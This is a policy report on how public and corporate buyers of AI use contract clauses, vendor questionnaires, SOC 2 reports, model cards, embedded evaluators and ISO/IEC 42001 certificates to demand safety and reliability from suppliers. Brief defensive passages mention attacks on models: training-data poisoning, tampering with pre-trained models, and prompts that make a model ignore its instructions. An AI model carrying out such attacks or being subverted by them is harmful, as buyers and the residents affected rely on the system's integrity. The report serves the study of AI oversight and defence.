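The clauses are voluntary. The Commission's name is on the cover, but a disclaimer describes them as a working document that does not reflect the Commission's official position. They are also not a complete contract, so the buyer still needs a main agreement covering payment, delivery dates, acceptance and liability.

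### What the high-risk version requires

Most of the supplier's duties under the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) begin before delivery. The supplier must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. It must then test the system against thresholds set in advance, in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. However, the supplier decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

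The supplier must also know where its training and test data came from, check the data for bias and gaps, and make sure they represent the people the system will affect. It must give the buyer enough technical documentation for the buyer or an outsider to judge whether the system complies. The documentation includes the system's design, a description of the training data, and signed and dated test reports. The supplier must update it whenever the system changes substantially.

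Once in use, the system must automatically log events that could reveal a danger. The supplier keeps the logs it controls and gives them to the buyer when the contract ends, and the buyer can opt for real-time access. The buyer's staff must be able to interpret the system's outputs, overrule them and stop the system. They must also watch for "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

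The clauses require an "appropriate" level of accuracy and security and leave the figures to an annex that the buyer fills in. A separate annex lists attacks the supplier may need to guard against, such as tampering with training data or with a pre-trained model inside the system.

The supplier also needs a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data handling and reporting serious incidents. Before delivery, it does a conformity assessment by checking its own procedures and documents against the clauses. No outsider takes part, so the assessment gives the buyer little more than an attestation. Naves had made both requirements optional in 2023. If the supplier later has reason to think that the AI system no longer complies, it must correct the system immediately and tell the buyer.

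The audit clause lets the buyer order an audit of the supplier's compliance once a year or when the supplier substantially changes the system, and the buyer can hire an independent auditor. The supplier must open its risk management system to the auditors, let them interview its staff and admit them to its premises. The buyer pays for the auditor. It also reimburses the supplier's reasonable costs, unless the audit finds that the supplier broke its obligations. A supplier that misses the deadline for fixing a defect is automatically in default.

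The buyer may publish the audit's conclusions. US federal agencies have a weaker right, because M-25-22 protects only their freedom to share test results internally. Publication would ease the free-rider problem a little, since one city's audit could inform every other city considering the same product, but the first city would still pay for the whole audit.

Apart from audits, the supplier normally gets no extra fee for meeting the clauses, so it will presumably include the cost in its price.

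The buyer owns the data it provides and any data sets the parties create under the contract. The supplier can use this data only to do the work, and must destroy it on request. The buyer can also demand copies of the supplier's own data sets. The parties can loosen these rules in an annex. The supplier must cover the buyer's losses from intellectual property or data protection lawsuits over the system.

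The light version has 15 articles, compared with 21 in the high-risk version, according to Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map*, a guide for lawyers. It leaves out quality management, conformity assessment and audits. But it requires the supplier to help the buyer assess effects on fundamental rights and explain individual decisions, two duties that are optional in the high-risk version. A buyer that knows about the audit clause can still copy it into a light contract.

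### What the law requires anyway

Most of the high-risk clauses repeat duties that the AI Act places on companies supplying high-risk systems. The exceptions are mainly the buyer's audit rights, its rights over data and the indemnities.

The statutory duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include hiring, education and law enforcement. For AI inside regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

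The delay makes the clauses more useful, because they were meant to fill the gap until the Act applied in full. If a city takes delivery of a high-risk system under these clauses in January 2027, its supplier has contractual duties from that day. Without the clauses, the supplier might have no corresponding legal duties until August 2030. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

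A contract also lets the buyer act without waiting for a regulator. A city that suspects a breach of the Act can complain to one, but under the clauses it can also send in an auditor and set a deadline for the supplier to fix the problem. If the supplier still fails, what the city can recover depends largely on the main agreement. If that agreement includes no penalty, the city may have little leverage except the threat of ending the contract.

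The AI Act, however, covers some things that the clauses don't. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must give information to firms that build on their models. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include threats to safety and loss of control over the model. These rules have applied since August 2025, whether or not a government buys anything, and enforcement began a year later.

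### A city buys a benefits-screening tool

Suppose a city hires a small software company to supply a tool for flagging housing benefit applications that look ineligible. The company builds it on a large developer's general-purpose model, which runs on the developer's servers. The AI Act treats systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, so the city adds the model clauses for high-risk systems to the contract.

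In the accuracy annex, the city allows the tool to wrongly flag at most 2 in every 100 eligible applicants (an illustrative figure). The seller must test for this before delivery, check whether the errors affect some groups more than others, and give caseworkers a way to overrule the tool. Six months later the developer updates its model, and the error rate rises to 5 in 100. The seller now has to fix the tool. It cannot make the developer retrain the model, but it could go back to the older version if the developer still offers it, add a second check, or switch to another developer's model.

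The clauses define the supplier as whoever supplies the system to the public body under the agreement. In this case, the supplier is the software company, and the table shows the consequences for the city.

| Clause | What the city can get from the seller | What it cannot demand from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | The origin and quality of data used to adapt and test the tool | An account of the data used to train the original model |
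| Documentation | How the seller used the model, and on what licence terms | Unpublished test results |
| Logs | Records under the seller's control | Records on the developer's own servers |
| Security | Protection of the tool against attack | Proof that the model weights are secure |
| Corrective action | A tool that meets the agreed limits | A change to the model |
| Audit | Interviews, risk files and access to premises | Any of these |

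The data clause causes the most trouble. It applies to all data sets used in developing the system, which could include everything the developer trained its model on. According to a drafting note, the clause assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data, but the software company has almost certainly never seen the developer's training data. If it signs the clause unchanged, it may be making a promise it cannot keep, so a careful seller would ask the city to narrow the clause.

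The clauses do not include a flow-down term. The city could add one, but the software company would then have to persuade a much larger developer to accept it, and American contractors told GSA that the big developers sell only on standard terms. The AI Act is more likely to help the software company, because it requires the developer to provide some information about the model regardless of the terms of their agreement.

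If the city bought directly from the developer, the developer would be the supplier and the auditors could visit its offices, but they would still be inspecting the risks of the city's system. Those risks include foreseeable misuse, such as a caseworker using the tool to reject applicants he dislikes. They don't include a stranger asking the developer's public chatbot for help with a biological weapon, because the stranger isn't using the city's system. The clauses therefore mainly protect the city and the people it makes decisions about. The procedures for reporting serious incidents and the defences against tampering come closest to developer safety practices.

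### The blank annexes

Sanchez-Graells, the procurement scholar who criticised Britain's regulation by contract, makes the same criticism of the European clauses, which he called "primarily an empty regulatory shell" in 2023. The annexes on accuracy, transparency and human oversight are blank, so the buyer must fill them in or point to a technical standard. He expects most public bodies to lack the skill to fill them in, so they will negotiate the contents with bidders or let bidders propose them. The few buyers expert enough to write good annexes could have managed without the clauses. He also warns that an inexperienced city may think the clauses have dealt with the risks.

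Sanchez-Graells also criticises the 2025 edition in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*. He finds no real change in its content and little practical help in the new commentary. He thinks buyers need a library of worked-out options for each annex, and he ultimately wants an independent authority to approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards they rely on.

Delays in writing those standards support his view. According to the European Parliament, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the official standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. A city filling in the accuracy annex today has no finished European standard on accuracy to copy from.

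Sanchez-Graells's verdict is too harsh in places. The rights to audit the supplier, keep its logs and control the city's data work with very little extra drafting. The 2025 edition also made quality management and conformity assessment part of the standard text, which is a real change even if the supplier does the checking. Some blanks are unavoidable because, as he has argued himself, no single accuracy figure suits every public use of software.

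Others are more comfortable leaving the details to buyers. In *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, a guide for privacy professionals, Wall argues that a contract has to depend on how the AI will be used, so the clauses cannot fit every purchase. He thinks even the light version may be overkill in many cases. He also suggests that suppliers can meet some clauses with what they already have, such as their security terms or a certificate for a recognised quality standard. (ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard written for AI, would be a closer fit.) *Beyond the Buzzwords*, from EIPA, a European institute that trains public officials, describes the clauses as "building blocks" and reminds buyers that data protection law imposes separate duties.

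These are reasonable defences of a flexible template, but they don't help a city that doesn't know what error rate to ask for. Sanchez-Graells's library would help while keeping the template flexible. For example, a city buying a benefits tool could start from the limits another city had used and adjust them.

### Use in tenders and the code of practice

It is unclear how many buyers have used the clauses. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that the network asked public authorities to record their use of the clauses with Public Sector Tech Watch, an online collection of cases. Its more than 900 entries were examples of public bodies using AI, not of contracts containing the clauses. Wall writes that the clauses are "rapidly becoming a reliable source of best practice standards" for private contracts, but gives no figures. Neither source shows how often the clauses appear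 in tenders, whether any supplier has refused them, or whether a developer has changed anything because of them.

There is also no clear evidence that public buyers require or favour developers who have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show how they comply with the AI Act, and one of its chapters covers the safety and security of the most advanced models. The model clauses came out a few months before the code and do not mention it.

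The city in the example could do this with little effort by requiring its seller to use only models from developers that have signed the safety chapter. The seller could check the Commission's list of signatories, and a developer on it would not have to do or agree to anything more. A developer that had not signed would lose the sale. This would work without a flow-down term, because the seller can comply by choosing a different model.

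The gain in safety might be small, though. The code helps developers meet duties that the Act imposes on them whether they sign or not. Signing also does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that an official standard would. The condition would put some pressure on developers that had not signed, but the city would still not know whether the signatories kept their promises.

### Sovereignty and safety

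The EU's pending legislation would use public purchasing much more forcefully, but mostly for a different purpose, digital sovereignty. This roughly means Europe's ability to make its own technology choices without depending too heavily on foreign suppliers. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) explains that the proposal responds to Europe's shortage of computing capacity and its reliance on non-EU cloud and AI providers. Many European organisations support the proposal, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. It was still going through the legislative process in November.

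Public bodies would have to assess their activities every two years and assign each one of four "assurance levels", according to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. The level would determine which cloud services they could buy. Unlike most EU procurement law, the rules would apply to purchases of any size. The lack of a minimum size would matter if European officials buy AI as informally as the American officials Johnson and colleagues interviewed.

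The levels depend on factors such as where data, staff and infrastructure are located. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* observes that a provider's ability to meet them depends less on its engineering than on its corporate structure and home country. An American cloud company could improve its security and still fail the higher levels because of who owns it.

Buyers of AI and cloud services would also have to consider "Union added value" alongside price, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) gives examples, such as whether the supplier designed parts of its hardware or software in the EU, or whether the product draws on EU-funded research.

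A separate proposal followed in September for public purchasing in general, which is worth around 15% of the EU's economic output. The European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules* describes a single regulation that would replace the existing rules and cut the number of purchasing procedures from five to three. The proposal also includes a preference for European suppliers, according to Euronews' *European Commission proposes EU preference in public procurement, excluding Chinese firms* (2026). AI accounts for only part of that 15%, so the figure is a poor measure of what a developer would lose by not selling to public buyers in the EU.

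These demands differ from safety demands, though the two are easy to confuse because both are presented as ways to get "trusted" technology. A European developer that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons could do well on the Union added value criterion, while an American developer would gain nothing under it for testing thoroughly. The two aims overlap mainly in security and continuity. A hospital that depends on a foreign model has good reason to worry that a foreign government could cut off its access, but guarding against this is a protection for the buyer.

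Even as a buyer protection, the cloud proposal has gaps. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a critique by a European digital-policy group, estimates that about 70% of public activities would sit at the lowest level. The largest American cloud companies could still qualify at the second level, and the third would generally exclude foreign control but allow exceptions for approved countries. The proposal restricts foreign companies from training AI on data generated by a service, but it does not explicitly cover all of the customer's data or restrict providers' own training on customer data within the EU. Open Future wants to ban any such training unless the public body explicitly agrees. M-25-22 already requires a similar ban in American agencies' contracts.

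Sovereignty rules could still affect how much leverage buyers have over safety. The cloud proposal encourages public bodies to use several suppliers and avoid lock-in, which would strengthen a buyer's threat to leave over a safety failure. A strict preference for European companies would weaken that threat if it excluded most of the leading developers, because buyers would have few suppliers to switch to.

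## Vendor questionnaires and the answers suppliers give

Few buyers use anything as detailed as the European clauses. Most begin with a vendor risk questionnaire, which a supplier answers before signing a contract and often again at renewal. At a bank or hospital group, the security or risk team usually sends it. In a city government, a privacy officer or the IT department may send it. The supplier's staff reply, often from a file of stored answers, and attach the company's policies and certificates. A reviewer then looks for gaps.

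A poor answer does not have to end the purchase. The reviewer can ask for more detail, add a contract term that covers the gap, get a manager to accept the risk in writing, or recommend a different supplier. Universities that use a shared questionnaire called HECVAT can mark items as "non-negotiable", according to EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4* (2025). They can also choose which categories count towards a product's score, so a university could ask about AI and leave the answers out of the score.

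HECVAT is one of several standard questionnaires that save suppliers from answering each customer separately. A supplier completes it once a year and can send the same copy to every university. A single new question on a standard form can therefore reach a great many suppliers.

### What four questionnaires cover

The GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet came about because San José's suppliers hesitated to explain how they used data. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, other governments had the same trouble, and about 50 agencies met in November 2023 to work on it together. They published the FactSheet in March 2024.

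The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 22 prompts, not counting those for the supplier's and product's names. The table below groups them roughly, though a few could go in more than one row.

| Kind of condition | Prompts | What suppliers must describe |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection and security | 1 | Security frameworks and certificates |
| Reliability | 7 | Test data, performance, likely errors, updates and monitoring |
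| Fair treatment of people affected by the buyer's use | 6 | Bias, explanations, accessibility and ways to report discrimination |
| Developer safety practices | 0 | |
| General description | 8 | Purpose, training data, type of model, responsible AI strategy and similar matters |

None of the prompts concerns tests for dangerous abilities or the security of model weights. The last one invites links to the supplier's "responsible AI strategy", and a frontier developer could answer with its safety framework, the document that sets out how it handles severe risks. On incidents, the coalition wants to know how an agency can report a problem to the supplier, but not whether the supplier will report problems to the agency. (The coalition's separate contract template does require an incident response plan, as Johnson and colleagues note.)

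The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a much longer questionnaire, with 320 questions about 247 security and governance measures (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). One of its 18 subject areas is model security, which includes protecting model weights. The format is also more structured than the coalition's. *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) gives the example "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" and leaves space for the supplier to justify its answer and provide evidence.

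Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), auditors check whether a company that trains models logs access to its weights, watches for attempts to steal a model, and cryptographically signs each version so that others can detect tampering. The company also needs a process for reporting material security breaches as its contracts and the law require. Its incident categories can include misbehavior by an AI agent, but the duty to notify others covers security breaches.

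The alliance also expects developers to test whether an attacker could damage or hijack their models, for example by poisoning the training data or writing prompts that get a model to ignore its instructions. The model security and incident measures do not include a test of whether a working model would help someone make a biological weapon.

Thousands of organisations use the questionnaire from Shared Assessments, a group that sets standards for managing supplier risk. Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon* says the 2026 edition draws on the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 to help buyers judge how suppliers collect data and how they train, deploy and monitor models. The stated aims of fairness, transparency and accountability mostly concern reliability and fair treatment. Mitratech, which is licensed to sell the questionnaire, says in *SIG 2026* that AI governance is now a standard requirement.

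HECVAT's AI section is conditional, according to SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0*, so a supplier whose product has no AI can skip it. The University of Massachusetts requires a completed HECVAT from every supplier of AI products. UMass says the purpose is to protect the data of students, staff and researchers, so the stated aim is buyer protection.

Drata, which sells compliance software, advises suppliers to prepare answers about the use of customer data in training, internal AI policies and safety monitoring. Of the four questionnaires, the alliance's comes closest to a developer safety practice because it covers model weights, though buyers probably care about weights mainly because a stolen or altered model could harm them.

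### What suppliers wrote

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined what suppliers wrote on the 39 FactSheets submitted to the coalition by October 2025, including some that were not public. Two researchers separately scored each form on a three-point scale, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, and then settled their disagreements.

The researchers also spent about 20 hours interviewing nine people who worked for suppliers and ten who worked for public agencies. The suppliers, none of which was a frontier developer, ranged from a one-person business to companies with up to 200 employees and sold products such as chatbots for residents and tools for evaluating bids.

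Suppliers did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. On training data, 7 forms got the top score, 10 the middle one and 22 the lowest. One supplier wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Another cited "tens of thousands of images" without describing them.

The answers on performance were no better. Suppliers gave no results on 21 forms, and on 18 of those they named a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. Other suppliers gave a number, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a reader could not tell how hard the test was. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so an agency could not compare two products by their scores.

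Many suppliers used the form to advertise, promising to "revolutionize government operations" or offering "always-available, tireless, and patient support". When asked about performance, one supplier reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. That figure is useful, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the reports.

Suppliers also did badly on governance, which includes the prompt about responsible AI strategy. Many left that prompt blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was in progress. It is the only place on the form where a safety framework would naturally go.

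The suppliers held back partly because they expected competitors to obtain their answers through public records requests, and one described its methods as "our edge". Many could not have answered fully anyway, because they had built their products on another company's model and knew little about how that company had trained it. Several suggested adding standard options for the common models, since "everyone is using GPT".

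That suggestion is a good one because, if each large developer filled in one entry for its model, hundreds of small sellers could refer to it instead of guessing. The coalition of federal suppliers that commented on GSA's clause wanted something similar, a government list of developers whose terms officials had already accepted. Both proposals would require the developer itself to answer, but only once.

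### How public staff used the forms

Agency employees disagreed about what the FactSheet was for. A finance specialist in a small city didn't want technical detail, only an explanation of how a product would solve the city's problem. Others wanted to judge quality and risk, and one said she always thought about training data because of the danger to women and people of color. The forms suited the finance specialist much better than the others. The GovAI Coalition checks whether a form is complete but generally does not check whether the answers are accurate, so each agency has to interpret them itself.

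The forms were more useful for starting a conversation. One supplier wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An agency learns little from that answer, but it has an obvious next question to ask. A privacy specialist described a supplier that answered imperfectly but honestly because it "felt safe in the relationship" and did not expect a trap. The agency and the supplier could then work on improving the system.

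Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that governments should keep the FactSheet for these early conversations and combine it with independent audits, pilots or their own tests. They also advise the coalition not to base its planned quality certification on the answers alone.

The sample is small and includes only suppliers that chose to submit a form, so suppliers in general may disclose even less. The researchers worked with the coalition's leaders and attended its meetings, which could have biased them in favor of the form, but their findings are critical of it. They think the same problems may affect other documents that companies write about themselves, including model cards.

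### Why cities accept poor answers

The city interviews by Johnson and colleagues help explain why a supplier can leave so much blank. They took place between December 2023 and June 2024, when the coalition was just starting. Seven of the eight cities the researchers invited took part, from all four major regions of the country. Most of the 19 employees worked in IT or innovation offices, and the others included purchasing and budget staff. Large cities were overrepresented. Smaller ones probably have a harder time, since their employees were less likely to know about resources such as the FactSheet. (Three of the researchers also worked on the FactSheet study, so the two are not fully independent.)

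Cities usually attached their AI questions to a formal request for proposals, but they made most of their AI purchases without one, so those vendors usually weren't asked. In one city, departments could buy cheap software without telling the IT office. An employee there used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent and might have exposed residents' information. Another city reviewed every product centrally, including donated ones.

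Suppliers also added AI features to software that cities already had. Because the city isn't making a new purchase, nobody has an obvious reason to send a questionnaire. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review that could also cover free and cheap tools. One built it into the online purchasing system that employees already used, which made its staff fairly confident that they would catch new AI products.

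Even when cities asked, suppliers often refused to answer. Some cited intellectual property and would not complete a FactSheet. Others would not disclose whether their training data contained copyrighted material or how accurate their products were for different demographic groups. Some refused to share model weights, which was reasonable on security grounds.

Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a competitive bid for translation software in which one company claimed that its accuracy figure was proprietary. The agency had to compare the bidders, and accuracy is an obvious measure of a translation tool.

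Cities had even less power once they had signed. Suppliers refused to let some cities turn off new AI features, keep their data out of training, or see data about their own residents. But one supplier was open about the limits of its autonomous drones, and the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of places where they were less accurate.

The IT director who rejected a supplier for withholding performance figures could rely on a rule that reviewers in some other cities lacked. Giving reviewers a veto would cost a city almost no money and would raise q, the chance of enforcement in the earlier formula, but the city would sometimes have to go without a product that a department wanted.

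The coalition gave cities some of the bargaining power they lacked alone. Hundreds of suppliers have used its FactSheet, and in practice those that want to join the coalition have to complete one. But most of the forms in the study contained no performance results, and governments have not yet penalized suppliers for leaving out important information.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

Agency staff who cannot judge a technical answer often look for a certificate or an outside report instead. The most familiar is SOC 2, an independent accountant's report on how a company protects the systems and data it handles for customers. The coalition gives SOC 2 as an example answer to its data protection prompt.

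Suppliers like to answer with a SOC 2 report because they can give the same one to every customer. Buyers do not have to read hundreds of individual answers, and on the matters the report covers, an outside auditor's opinion is better evidence than a supplier's own statement.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria for SOC 2 reports. Every report covers security, and a company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", meaning whether a system processes data completely and accurately. In a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses how the company's controls are designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year. For example, the accountant might check that the company removed departing employees' access to customer data on time.

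None of this tests an AI model. A company could have an excellent SOC 2 report and still sell a chatbot that gives residents wrong answers about their benefits. The accountant who writes the report also does not check whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

The report might offer some reassurance about model weights, depending on which systems the company included. The Cloud Security Alliance tells its auditors to check whether an outside report covers the places where a developer trains its models, because a report on only the customer-facing service could leave them out. Even a report that covers them does not show that the developer could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

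When a supplier builds its product on another company's model, the accountant's report may not cover the model's developer, because the accountant can exclude the supplier's own suppliers from the examination. The buyer of a small company's chatbot, for example, would then need a second report from the developer. Some suppliers also offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

### Model cards and resident evaluators

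A buyer can get better evidence about a frontier model by asking the seller which model and version the product uses, then reading the developer's model card. A small seller can answer that question without investigating the developer. The leading developers' cards often include results from tests of the model's ability to hack and to help with biological weapons. Federal agencies must request a model card when they buy an LLM.

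The developer still chooses what to include in a model card, but the card is public, so researchers who use the model can challenge doubtful claims. They cannot do this with answers in a private questionnaire. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, outside auditors also examine a sample of cards for accuracy and check that the developer validates its claims about safety as well as performance. A supplier can enter the alliance's public registry with only a self-assessment (Level 1), so a buyer who wants an outside check should ask for Level 2, which requires an audit.

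Since late 2026, buyers have had another possible source of information besides suppliers' own answers. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

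In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator inside the company can compare a developer's public claims with its internal records, which customers cannot do by sending a questionnaire. Very few customers would pay for such an inspection on their own, but they can all read the findings for free if the report is published.

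The arrangements have weaknesses as evidence for a purchase. A customer cannot choose what the evaluators investigate, and the agreed scope might omit the subject the customer cares about. Redactions could remove the most important detail, though some are sensible because a full account of a security weakness would help an attacker. A delay could also extend past the purchase, and the customer might sign a three-year contract a month before learning of a problem.

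A careful buyer could ask the developer which subjects the evaluators were allowed to examine, and whether the developer had requested any redactions or delays for the model on sale. These questions are short and factual, and the evaluators would know if the answers were false.

### How much a questionnaire can achieve

Questionnaires arguably help even when nobody checks the answers, because they leave a written record. If a city later finds that its chatbot is unreliable, it can look up what the supplier promised. The public registry of FactSheets also lets other buyers and researchers compare answers, which is how the gaps came to light.

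However, a recorded answer as vague as "high accuracy" gives the city very little to hold the supplier to. A blank answer has some value because it shows that the buyer asked the question and bought the product without an answer, but this is more likely to embarrass the buyer than the supplier.

The second argument is that suppliers can be liable for false statements. A buyer that relies on a false answer may be able to sue for misrepresentation, and its case will usually be easier if it made the answers part of the contract. This gives suppliers a reason not to lie, but also a reason to be vague, since a claim of "thoughtful design" is hard to prove false. Kuehnert and colleagues found that legal risk was one reason suppliers were reluctant to disclose more.

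Narrower questions would help. A supplier can answer "Describe your approach to safety" with marketing, whereas "Did anyone outside the company test this version for help with biological weapons, and where are the results?" requires a yes or no and a document. A supplier could still refuse to answer, but it would be harder to hide the refusal in a general statement about its values. The alliance's questionnaire is better designed than the FactSheet in this respect.

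Questionnaires may also draw managers' attention to a problem within their own company. An engineer who wants money for better security can tell them that 40 customers have asked about it. The suppliers who wrote that their governance work was "in progress" may have started it because customers asked, but they may equally have written that to fill the space. Neither study measured whether suppliers changed their practices after receiving a questionnaire, and their examples of cooperation concern how well a product worked for the agency using it.

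The argument is even weaker for a frontier developer's safety work. Most of the questions go to vendors that use the developer's models, and they often answer as best they can without contacting it. A vendor that does not know how the developer tested the model can write "not available" and still win the contract. Unless the vendor loses business over that answer, it has little reason to press the developer for the information or look for another developer.

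## ISO/IEC 42001 certification as a condition of sale

A supplier can also answer a customer's questions about AI with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which an outside auditor awards after checking how the supplier manages its AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which develop technical standards, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023.

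ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation makes decisions rather than the products themselves. A product standard for toasters might limit how hot the casing can get. A management-system standard would require the toaster company to set its own limit, put somebody in charge of the problem, and keep records of that person's work. ISO 9001 for quality, ISO 14001 for environmental management and ISO 27001 for information security work the same way.

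### What a company has to do

IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains that the company must first work out which internal and external issues matter and what interested parties, such as customers, expect. The company then sets the scope, meaning the products and activities the management system will cover. Next, senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for carrying it out.

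Next, the company assesses the risks of its AI and decides how to treat each one. It must also complete an impact assessment covering matters such as safety and fairness, according to *Information technology*, iTeh Standards' summary of the standard. This is the most promising requirement for people outside the contract, because the company has to consider consequences for individuals and society as well as itself.

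An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, such as keeping event logs and documenting where data came from. RiskProfs, a compliance website, sorts them under nine objectives, including impact assessment, system development, data governance and relationships with other companies. A company chooses the controls that fit its risks and justifies leaving out the others in a document called a statement of applicability. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

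The company must then audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what went wrong. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* lists the records an organisation would typically keep, including risk assessments, impact assessments and evidence that staff are competent.

### How the audit works

A company seeking certification hires a private certification body, because ISO does not carry out audits itself. The auditors usually read the company's documented procedures first and then visit to see whether staff follow them. They interview people and examine a sample of records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year and a full audit before renewal.

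Certificates tend to state their limits plainly. Google has held one for its quality management system since June 2021. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2026) states that, because auditors work from samples, it does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". It also does not allow Google to label its products as certified.

Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The ANSI National Accreditation Board does this in the United States, and in January 2026 the UK Accreditation Service accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution (BSI). A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what certifiers need to audit AI management competently (ISO (2025)). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that auditors need specific competence criteria because the market is so new. ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, after Google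 and Anthropic had obtained their first certificates.

### How two companies could earn the same certificate

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot to businesses and offers a free public chatbot that runs on the same model. It limits the scope of its management system to the business product. It scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for severity, multiplies the two, and decides to accept anything up to 6. (The numbers are illustrative, and companies choose their own method.)

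One risk on the company's list is that a customer's employee will use the chatbot to help make a biological weapon. Staff rate this risk 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity. The score is 5, so the company accepts the risk and does nothing more. A more cautious competitor rates the risk the same way but accepts only scores up to 4, so it has to act, perhaps by adding a filter or commissioning tests.

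Both companies could get a certificate. An auditor would check that each had followed its own method, recorded its reasons and obtained its managers' approval. The auditor might well challenge a likelihood score given without reasoning, but would not normally test how the model answers questions about viruses. The first company's certificate would also not cover the free chatbot, where a stranger would be most likely to ask such questions.

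### Which developers have a certificate

Several leading developers have one, but the scopes differ:

- Google. Manfra (2024), the head of risk and compliance at Google Cloud, announced its certificate on December 18, 2024. Google Cloud now lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as certified. It does not mention the work of training the Gemini models.
- Anthropic. The company announced its certificate on January 13, 2025 (Anthropic (2025)). The certifier was Schellman, an audit firm. Anthropic lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work.
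- OpenAI. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a management system covering its "consumer and business AI products and models", the broadest scope of the group, but gives no date.
- Microsoft. Its certificate covers Security Copilot and the models it offers through Azure AI Foundry, which include OpenAI's, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*.

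Gauthier and Leist explain in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite models. CEPA, a policy research centre, also lists Amazon's cloud business as certified. Its list does not include Meta or xAI, but it may be incomplete.

OpenAI's case shows why a buyer should ask to see the certificate itself. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table dated July 28, shows which audits cover each of its products but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four ISO standards, but not this one. A customer could read these pages and still not know when the certificate started or whether it covers a particular product.

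Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google failed GAO's November 2026 terrorism test, but the companies may still have complied with ISO/IEC 42001. A company can identify this risk, reduce it as far as its own policy requires, and keep its certificate even though its model still sometimes gives dangerous answers. One Anthropic document rightly lists the certificate separately from the company's pre-release model testing.

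### Microsoft's demand on its suppliers

Microsoft asks its own suppliers for this kind of evidence. Its *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) states that "All suppliers providing AI Systems will be required to provide Independent Assurance options." A supplier can either pay an independent assessor to check it against Section K, the AI part of Microsoft's data protection requirements, or submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

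The rule applies to companies that develop or control an AI system they provide to Microsoft. Its examples include large language models, so a frontier developer selling its model to Microsoft would appear to be covered. It also applies to companies that install or run AI systems for Microsoft, including systems somebody else built. These companies need their own certificate or assessment, but Microsoft does not require them to obtain one from the developer of the underlying model.

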